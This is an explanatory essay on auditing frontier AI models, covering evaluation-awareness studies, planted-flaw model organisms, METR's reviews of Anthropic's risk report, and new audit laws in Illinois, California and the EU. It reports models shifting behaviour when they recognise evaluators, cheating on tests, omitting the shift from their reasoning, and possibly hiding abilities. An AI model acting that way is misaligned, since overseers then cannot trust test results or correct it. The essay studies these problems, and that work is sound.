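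The inference can fail if the tests leave out even a small part of real use. Suppose 1% of uses are conversations that last for days, which the tests don't cover, and the model fails in one in a hundred of them. That makes 10,000 failures a day. The auditor could run ten million more of her short tests without seeing any of these failures.

The formula also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose it fails in 2% of real uses, but detects 999 out of every 1,000 tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only ten of the 10,000 tests then show how it behaves in use. It has a 0.98^10, or 82%, chance of passing those ten too. The auditor would probably report a ceiling of 30,000 failures a day when the real number is two million.

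An AI model can behave differently when it is being audited. So can a hotel manager, which is why auditors like to arrive without warning, but an accountant could at least assume that a ledger would read the same whoever opened it.

### When the examiner changes the answers

In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study with Transluce, an independent nonprofit AI lab, on what happens when a model can tell who is using it. Some software, such as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, routinely gives the model the email address of the user's account.

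The researchers tested Claude with 280 users. Seventy were well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers, and another 70 had the same employers but invented names. The rest were celebrities from outside AI and members of the public. Claude did the same tasks for each of them. It chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and stated how confident it was that it would act that way. It also estimated its chances of solving hard problems, graded other answers, and responded to requests that might or might not be harmful.

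On average, the differences were small. Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident about its own behaviour with well-known people in AI than with ordinary users, and 1.5 points less confident about hard problems. It also graded them 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale, and refused their borderline requests about as often as anyone else's. An auditor could ignore shifts of this size in most tests.

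The effects were much larger for a few people. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to be suspicious of the linguist Emily Bender. Zhong and colleagues ranked all 280 users by the overall size of the effect. Safety researchers, who are also the people most likely to be testing a model, took eight of the top ten places, though they made up only 23 of the users.

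Models other than Claude also showed the effect. Of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence when Askell was the user than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. But the people who produce the largest shifts differ between models. When the researchers repeated the full comparison on a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, Askell ranked 45th for size of shift.

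An auditor can get round this problem by using a false name, as restaurant critics do when they book. But tests that use invented people and companies, as many already do, may miss whatever a model does only when it recognises someone real and powerful. Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful in their narrow set of tasks, but they worry that a similar habit could one day lead a model to hide an ability from its examiners or manipulate an important user.

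The reasoning that many models write out before they answer may not show an auditor that their behaviour shifts depending on who the user is. When Askell was the user, Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, mentioned who the user was in 30% of these passages. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in fewer than 3%, although their behaviour still shifted. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found more generally that many of the properties people rely on to oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

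AI models do not always behave better when they are being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six models studied did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a correct description moved the results in the opposite direction from a wrong one. A model that misidentifies what its examiners want may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

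Claude Fable 5.2 seems to differ from those models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the model cheated in 34% of attempts at a test where cheating was one way to reach the goal. After peralice added a line saying that the test was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single test, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, an auditor could not assume that what she had learned about one version applied to the next, even from the same company.

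Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, so here at least an auditor has a standard. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a definite choice. The figures for three other recent models were between 32% and 36%. cheema rightly complains that the company offers little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour. Readers can't correct for the effect if they know that 43% of the evidence may be distorted but not by how much or in which direction.

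Taking a second set of readings without warning was the remedy that worked in Gujarat. Similarly, OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it "doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that randomly sampling real conversations does not help anyone anticipate new problems. Both are partly right. If a model failed 0.03% of the time, a random sample of 10,000 real uses would contain about three failures, so sampling can reveal a common fault. By then, though, the public would already have faced 30,000 failures a day, and sampling would find a fault too late if it did its damage the first time it occurred.

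### Flaws that someone planted

An auditor could test her methods on a model whose flaw somebody already knows. Researchers make such models by deliberately training a flaw into them, and call them model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. The idea is the same as putting false bookings into the hotel's system.

In a blind version of the exercise, the people who plant the flaw keep it secret from the people who look for it. Suppose a company trains a model to steer customers towards one brand of insurance and to deny doing so. It gives the model to ten teams of auditors and tells them only that something is wrong. If nine teams find the flaw, the company has evidence that auditors can detect such a flaw. It could not get this evidence from any number of audits that found nothing wrong, because it would not know whether there was a flaw to find.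 The result applies only to auditors with the same access as those teams. A team that can read the training data can search it for mentions of insurance, while a team that can only send the model messages has to think of asking about insurance.

Suppose the auditors now examine an ordinary model that, as far as anyone can judge, has a 20% chance of containing a serious hidden flaw. They find nothing. If their methods catch 90% of flaws and never raise a false alarm, the chance that the model has one falls to:

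(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%

That is strong reassurance, but the 90% detection rate was measured on planted flaws. If the same methods catch only 30% of the flaws that arise by accident, the chance falls only to 14.9%, yet the auditors would write the same report.

There are several reasons to expect a difference. Auditors who know that a flaw exists keep looking until they find it, whereas in an ordinary audit they have to decide when to stop, and nobody is disappointed if they stop early. Someone also had to think of the planted flaw, so the exercise leaves out any kind of fault nobody has thought of. A flaw planted through a short burst of special training may leave clearer or fainter traces than one that built up over months. Finally, the teams can check their answer against the truth, but an auditor who finds an odd pattern in an ordinary model may never learn whether it meant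 anything.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on this kind of evidence. It deals with misalignment, meaning aims or habits that a model's developers did not intend. Anthropic concludes that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and has gone unnoticed. It supports this conclusion with four narrower claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained the models in question, and tests of the finished models. From the experiments alone, Anthropic calls hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely", which seems appropriately modest given the limits of evidence from planted flaws.

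The four claims support one another less if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose three checks each miss a certain flaw one time in five. If they miss it for unrelated reasons, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. If a shared weakness makes them miss it in the same cases, all three will miss it one time in five, and the second and third checks add nothing. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which could weaken the tests of both the earlier models and the new ones at once.

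### METR's review of the risk report

On 20 October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside opinion on this part of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's training or safeguards. They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

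The two judgements are compatible. Someone can be confident that a toddler will not steal a car without knowing anything about the toddler's honesty. An argument from limited ability is also somewhat easier to test than one from good character, because a test understates a model's abilities only if the testers fail to draw them out or the model hides them. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, although it admits that their hidden capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

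Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the risk report, so they assessed Anthropic's written argument without examining the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut parts of it, but it made no cuts. The reviewers made minor changes in response to the company's comments and kept all their conclusions.

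The reviewers' access still made a difference. They saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public risk report, which led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been more reassured than the reviewers were.

Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Their agreement with Anthropic therefore provides little information, like a clean opinion from a lenient audit. Their criticism is more useful because it shows which part of the company's argument the conclusion depends on and which parts could not support it alone.

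Few audit opinions are as frank. A hotel accountant writing this way would tell the owner that the profit figure is probably about right, mainly because the hotel is too small for anyone to steal much, and that the books could not rule out a theft. The accountant would be giving some assurance while stating how little supports it, which is close to the graduated opinion that MPs wanted after the banking crisis.

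The public may hear the review's conclusion but not how weak the evidence for it was. "METR agrees that risk is low" is a true summary of the review and fits in a headline. Nobody seems to have measured what investors, ministers or customers took from the review. If they would have been just as reassured by one that left out the weakness of the evidence, then the review worked as a ritual for them, however critical it was.

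METR has refused to endorse a conclusion before. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its claim about the risk of models automating AI research. It then issued an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the same lines, whereas an auditor in Gujarat who did this would have lost the client. Such a revision can improve the argument for a model's safety, but it does not make the model safer.

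METR had much more material for its next review, including a private version of the August report and a large amount of unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The better access may have helped METR reach that finding, but the October review dealt with a different risk, so comparing the two cannot show how much access matters.

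Both reviews covered models from July. The October opinion rested mainly on what those models could not do, so it needs renewing whenever a more capable model arrives. By 11 November, three weeks after METR published the opinion, people outside Anthropic were already testing Fable 5.2.

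## What must AI auditors check under the new laws, and would it be enough?

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report to assess whether the risk from Anthropic's models was low, and Anthropic could have blocked the review. Illinois has decided that the largest developers must accept an outside audit, but a narrower one that checks whether they followed their own safety plans.

### Did the developer follow its own plan?

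The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, it is the first American law to require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly outside audit. The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a total that includes those used for later modifications, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Shortly before the signing, MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026) gave the act's effective date as 1 January 2027, with most practical duties starting by 2028.

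Each of these developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" and update it every year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists what the framework must address, including how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, governs itself, and handles models that only its own staff use. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developer then hires an auditor. According to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*, the auditor's task is to verify that the developer complied with its framework.

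An audit of this kind can punish a developer for making precise promises. Suppose one company commits in its framework to running 200 tests for help with biological weapons before each release, and it runs 196. A rival commits to "appropriate testing" and runs 20. The auditor has to report a breach at the company that tested more, and can give the rival a clean opinion. This gives both companies a reason to prefer vague commitments when they next update their frameworks. Quality certificates have the same problem, since a hotel can hold one and still serve cold toast.

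Publishing the frameworks discourages vagueness to some extent, since journalists and rivals can read them and mock a vague one. To test whether this outweighs the pressure from audits to be vague, researchers could count the commitments in each framework that are specific enough for an auditor to find broken. They could do this before the first audits and again two years later. If the number falls, the audits are making the frameworks worse.

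Checking that a company keeps its promises still has some value. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a New York Times report of 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor could discover something like that without understanding the model, by asking who raised a warning, who received it and what happened next.

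### California's auditors without clients

SB 813, one of two laws California's governor signed on 9 September 2026, creates a class of approved auditors called independent verification organizations. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for approving them and for suspending those that mislead the state, have conflicts of interest or keep poor records. But the law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, states that no developer has to hire one or undergo an audit.

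The law defines an audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a developer needs in order to comply with state law. This is a very clear example of what Michael Power calls the control of control. For frontier models, the main state law is an earlier one that requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. An auditor in California may therefore end up asking much the same question as one in Illinois.

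The June draft of the bill, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), was more ambitious. A seven-member commission would have written two standards for AI systems, a minimum one for compliance and an advanced one that required "demonstrable outcomes" for safety. Auditors would have judged whether a system's risk was acceptable given its purpose and the people it could harm. AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it. By September, the bill no longer included the commission or either standard.

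The change fits the pattern Power described, in which a control that is easy to check replaces an outcome that is hard to measure. This doesn't show that his explanation is right. He would stress that nobody knew how to write the outcome standard, but the trade associations' opposition could have led to the same change even if somebody had known.

The organisations will report to the state every year on their methods, their funding and changes in how they run themselves. SB 813 does not require them to report what they found. They may redact trade secrets and security matters if they describe the kind of material they removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

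A developer might volunteer for an audit because it helps in court. SB 813 makes an audit under a recognised standard relevant, but not conclusive, evidence in lawsuits over harm from an AI system. This could reward careful developers, but it could also lead a developer to look for the cheapest audit that a judge will take seriously. The DNA laboratories' compliance with an undemanding standard counted in favour of their evidence in a similar way. The agency must state prominently on its website that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. This disclaimer is meant to narrow the expectations gap, but a customer who sees "state-designated auditor" in an advertisement will probably not visit the agency's website.

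The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors, and only those on it may offer or conduct an AI audit. The law also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to Fox-Sowell (2026) in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. Under an earlier version of the bill, summarised by LegiPlex, auditors would have submitted their detailed reports to the auditee.

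Virginia is the third state covered in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws and advised lawmakers on them. Virginia does not yet require any AI audits. Its law, HB 797, calls for a legislative commission to study how the state could license AI auditors and to recommend a bill, which legislators may consider in early 2027. In Congress, independent verification is still only proposed, as in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June.

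### Four layers of control

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. It is voluntary, and Trump called it morally binding. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers:

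1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
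4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

Only the staff who run the controls have to look at a model. The internal team, the outside auditor and the board committee could all do their jobs by reading reports about the controls, or reports about those reports. But an auditor could also meet the accord's wording with a much more demanding check. Suppose a company has a monitor that is supposed to stop a model from breaking into other computers. The auditor would count as assessing whether the monitor works if she read a log showing that it was on all year, or if she staged fifty break-ins and counted how many it stopped.

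In the Fortune article *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) complains that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's controls and then returns as the independent auditor to judge them. Without these definitions, two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai is right about the gap, although she runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of AI and would probably gain business from stricter rules about who qualifies.

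The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they may fill some of these gaps themselves. The accord also mentions that governments might eventually turn the measures into law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, took comfort from it within a day of the signing, before any auditor had reported under it. He said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

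### Europe's conformity assessment

The European Union regulates many AI systems much as it regulates lifts and toys. Before selling a "high-risk" system, such as software that sorts job applicants or scores people for credit, a provider must show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. These cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. This process, called conformity assessment, ends with a signed declaration and the CE mark that lifts and toys also carry.

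For most uses the act lists as high-risk, including hiring, the provider assesses the system itself. This is not an audit, because nobody else gives an opinion. Outside assessors, known as notified bodies, mainly assess AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices, and some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits.

The provider chooses and pays the notified body, but when that body assesses one of these biometric systems, it can examine the training and test data and run its own tests. If it still cannot tell whether the system complies after every other check, it can get access to the trained model. The provider cannot legally sell the system in the EU without the notified body's certificate.

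These duties were set to start in August 2026, but technical standards were late, and EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. General-purpose models such as Claude do not go through conformity assessment. Separate rules require developers of the most capable ones to test them and reduce serious risks.

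### Who chooses, who sees and what follows

| Scheme | What someone checks | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Access | What becomes public | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Whether the developer followed its own framework | The developer | The act sets requirements | The act sets requirements for publishing results | The state has evidence that the developer did not carry out its framework |
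| California (SB 813) | Controls needed to comply with state law, if the developer wants an audit | The developer, at market rates | Left to the two parties | No duty to publish findings | No set penalty, but a court may consider the audit |
| White House accord | Whether the company's controls work | The company | Left to the company | No duty to publish | The board committee should make sure the company fixes the problem |
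| EU, most listed uses | Whether the system meets the act's requirements | Nobody, because the provider assesses itself | Not applicable | A declaration and an entry in an EU database | The provider must fix the system before selling it |
| EU, notified body (biometric systems) | The same requirements | The provider | Documents, data and sometimes the model | Little beyond the certificate | No certificate, so no legal sale |

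Wherever the table lists an outside auditor, the auditee chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. California forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but the auditor's future income can still depend on it. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for another four years. If there is a 50% chance that the developer will hire someone else after a bad report, the auditor's expected loss from issuing one is $2 million. Only a handful of companies earn enough to fall under the Illinois audit requirement, so the auditor may struggle to replace the client.

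A government could remove this incentive by collecting a fee from each developer and assigning the auditors itself. None of these schemes does this, although the Gujarat researchers published their results in 2013 and the change would not require understanding how neural networks work.

The schemes also differ in the consequences of a finding. The notified body is the only outside assessor in the table who can keep a system off the market. In June 2026, Amodei proposed giving American regulators a similar power over frontier models, following the example of aviation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he wanted qualified outsiders to test models above a threshold of computing power for risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government would block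 or reverse the release of a model that did not meet high safety standards. Because a bad finding could then stop a release, developers would have more reason to find a lenient tester, and it would matter more who chooses the tester.

### A profession that does not exist

CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a column first published in the Chicago Tribune, complains that the Illinois act requires an audit but "describes a profession that does not exist". Many firms already sell what are called AI audits, as the reports on New York's hiring tools show. But being able to calculate an impact ratio does not qualify someone to judge a developer's defences against model theft.

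Krywko reports Maurice Chiodo's view that an audit team needs every role the development team has, because it cannot audit a role it lacks. Such a team would need specialists in training data, security and biology, among others, and developers are already competing for the same people. An Illinois auditor could manage with fewer specialists, since checking whether a company ran the tests it promised takes less expertise than judging whether those were the right tests. A shortage of experts therefore pushes auditors towards checking procedures, just as accountants in hospitals checked committees because they could not judge surgery.

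Desai thinks an audit needs both accounting firms' skill in testing controls and documenting their work and technical evaluators' knowledge of how models misbehave. Desai points to a joint scheme from the American accountants' professional body and the company AIUC that combines an established examination of a firm's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Frequent testing suits systems that change this often, but it doesn't help if the tests are poor.

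The Transparency Coalition expects reputation to keep auditors honest, as it is supposed to in finance. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after the fraud at Enron came out. But Andersen had approved Enron's accounts even though it had spent almost ninety years building its reputation. A specialist AI auditor founded last year has much less reputation to lose. If it has only two clients, it may worry more about keeping them than about a scandal that might never happen.

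The lack of AI auditors is not a good reason to avoid creating the profession, but a state register gives auditors standing before anyone has measured their competence. California could reduce this risk by requiring applicants to find faults planted as a test. SB 813 requires applicants to show that they are competent but lets the agency decide how, so the agency could use such a test.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

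On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. To let others verify a slowdown, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies. At Anthropic, they would have about the same access as the company's own risk teams and could publish what they found. Anthropic could redact legally privileged, proprietary or security-sensitive material, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

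Chiodo called the proposal "extremely naive". He told Krywko that evaluators who have a badge and a desk and enjoy the Friday drinks become part of the company and find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Banking offers some evidence that evaluators who work inside a company can come to defer to it. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed examiners inside large banks, and after the 2008 crisis it asked Columbia professor David Beim to review its supervision. His 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks they supervised, and one person told him that capture had set in within three weeks. America's nuclear regulator also keeps resident inspectors at power plants, but they are government employees and normally have to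 move to another plant after seven years. Rotation weakens friendships, but it would do less about financial pressure if the evaluator's employer still depended on the AI developer for its contract. Gujarat's factories had to change auditors at least every three years and still got false reports.

An evaluator who works in the building still learns things that a visitor cannot, such as that a team skipped a test to meet a deadline or that nobody reads the monitor's alerts at weekends. Auditors would probably have to spend a lot of time there to get the access to people that Chiodo himself wants.

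Power's *The Audit Explosion* addresses this trade-off. It contrasts checking from a distance, in which outside experts reduce the work to a few numbers after the event, with checking by people close to the work, who use several kinds of evidence, rely more on judgement and can react while the work is going on. Power thought Britain had moved too far towards distant checking and wanted a better balance. Embedded evaluators would move AI auditing in the direction he recommended.

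The two kinds of checking fail for different reasons, so a company could use one to check the other. Suppose an embedded evaluator reports that the company usually answers the monitor's alerts within an hour. A second evaluator who has never visited the company can stage twenty incidents at odd times and measure the delay. If the company takes two days to respond on a Sunday, the embedded evaluator has either missed something or become too friendly with the company. The second evaluator would need advice from someone inside to know to try a Sunday. This arrangement fails if both evaluators work for a firm that the developer can dismiss.

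Redaction is harder to deal with. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right in its first proposal to hold things back has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redaction to be a political and commercial question, not a technical one. But some secrecy is unavoidable, because a report that explains exactly how to get a weapon recipe out of a model should not be public.

Anthropic had suggested a partial answer in a June policy proposal. An outside evaluator would read a developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review that judged, among other things, whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's October review suggests this can work, since it let readers learn that the redactions mattered without revealing the redacted material. Readers still had to trust the reviewers about how much the redactions mattered, and another company might not let its reviewers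 disclose that they mattered at all.

Evaluators may find it easier to verify a slowdown than to judge whether a model is safe. A large training run uses thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and the power company keeps its own record of what it supplied. But a developer can also improve a model with better methods that need no extra power, and these are much harder to detect from electricity records.

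### Who should watch the auditors?

David Manheim and colleagues argued in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that writing standards for AI audits could do harm if the standards multiply and nobody keeps them up to date. They proposed a permanent board to develop and revise audit methods, like those in other industries. They also wanted audits to cover the whole process of developing a system, not just the finished product.

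A board could prevent a company from choosing the easiest of ten standards. It could also withdraw a test once models had learned to recognise it. SB 813 gives California's agency part of this role by requiring it to review its criteria regularly. The June draft was more specific, requiring a review at least once a year. Even a yearly review would be slow when several new frontier models appear in a single autumn.

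Such a board would also need to inspect individual audits, as the PCAOB does. SB 813 lets the agency suspend an auditor but does not require it to inspect any audits, so it may learn about a bad audit only from a complaint or a disaster. An inspector of AI audits should also repeat some of the tests, because well-kept records would show only that the auditor had followed her method.

It also matters who sits on these boards. California's abandoned commission would have had two members from AI businesses, alongside an academic, representatives of workers and civil society, the attorney general and the president of the state's accountancy board. Under the law as signed, working groups will advise the agency, and they must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers have knowledge that nobody else has, but they also share an interest in tests that all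 their employers can pass.

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues surveyed audits in finance, health and environmental regulation. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold the makers of algorithms to account, and that accountability depended on how governments designed the system around the audit. They recommended a national system for reporting incidents, a body to oversee auditors, and better access and protection for outsiders not hired by the audited company.

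Incident reports help auditors know what to look for, which a standards board cannot work out by itself. An auditor who reads that three companies' models broke out of their test environments will check the test environment at a fourth. Illinois will have such reports because it requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. But its auditors check the developer's framework, and if the framework does not cover test environments, an auditor could complete the audit without examining one.

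None of the American schemes gives rights to auditors the company did not hire. Such auditors found the flaws in face classification and in the hospital program. A frontier developer can let a hired auditor check its framework and still close the account of a student who tests the model without permission. Legal protection for such testing would cost the state very little, though it would have to exclude people who only claim to be doing research.

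The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. All three warnings are relevant to the new laws. A developer's framework contains only the causes of risk its writers thought of. Illinois's law concentrates on catastrophic risks, so its audits will not help a job applicant rejected by a biased program. California's law could protect companies more than the public if judges give much weight to an easy audit.

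### Start now or wait for something better?

Anthropic argued for starting early in a 2024 post that the Californian committee quotes. It said that nobody yet knew which standards AI systems should meet, and that the way to find out was to "prototype such a regime and generate evidence about it". Developers would learn to keep better records, auditors would gain experience, and lawmakers could tighten the rules later. Waiting would also have a drawback, since companies release new models whether or not anyone has agreed how to audit them.

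If lawmakers reject imperfect audits, there may be no audits for a long time. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) observes that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors intend, and that there is little agreement about which risks matter most. Researchers might take ten years to settle these questions.

Auditing can improve, but for medical devices in Europe it did so only after inspectors who did not work for the auditor uncovered a fraud. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times, always with notice, and never examined the business records or the implants. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of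 women had received them. The EU's medical device rules, adopted in 2017, require unannounced visits at least once every five years.

Auditors learn little from practice if they never discover their mistakes. Suppose two audited developers seriously break their frameworks each year, and careful auditors catch 90% of such breaches while careless ones catch 50%. In the first year, careful auditors have an 81% chance of catching both breaches and careless ones have a 25% chance, so catching both is weak evidence that the state's auditors are careful. The difference is clear after five years and ten breaches, when careful auditors have a 74% chance of having caught at least nine and careless ones have a 1% chance. This assumes that every missed breach eventually comes to light, which is optimistic.

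The state could get the same information in a year by arranging for developers to plant ten breaches in their records, such as a failed safety test that nobody followed up, and counting how many the auditors find. It could also check each serious incident against the developer's last audit before it, and publish the cases in which the auditor had given a clean opinion. Illinois will have the incident reports and audit results by about 2028, so it could make this comparison without a new law.

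A weak certificate can also discourage people from seeking a better one. Once a company has paid for an audit, its lawyers can cite it, its customers may stop asking questions, and its auditor has a business to protect. CDT judges that New York City's law on hiring software, passed in 2021, appears too narrow in scope to have changed employers' behaviour much. SB 813 adds another risk by directing the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that companies have obtained to meet similar requirements elsewhere. This saves money when the audit is good, but a poor one can satisfy several governments at once and give each of them less reason to commission its own.

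Governments can start with imperfect audits and still protect themselves against this. They could make every certificate expire when the developer releases a more capable model, and end the whole scheme on a set date unless someone shows that its auditors catch planted faults. The June draft of SB 813 offered partial protection by allowing the commission to run voluntary pilot programmes to test how well its standards worked. Lawmakers removed both the pilots and the standards, so California will begin approving auditors without the experiments that were the best argument for starting early.
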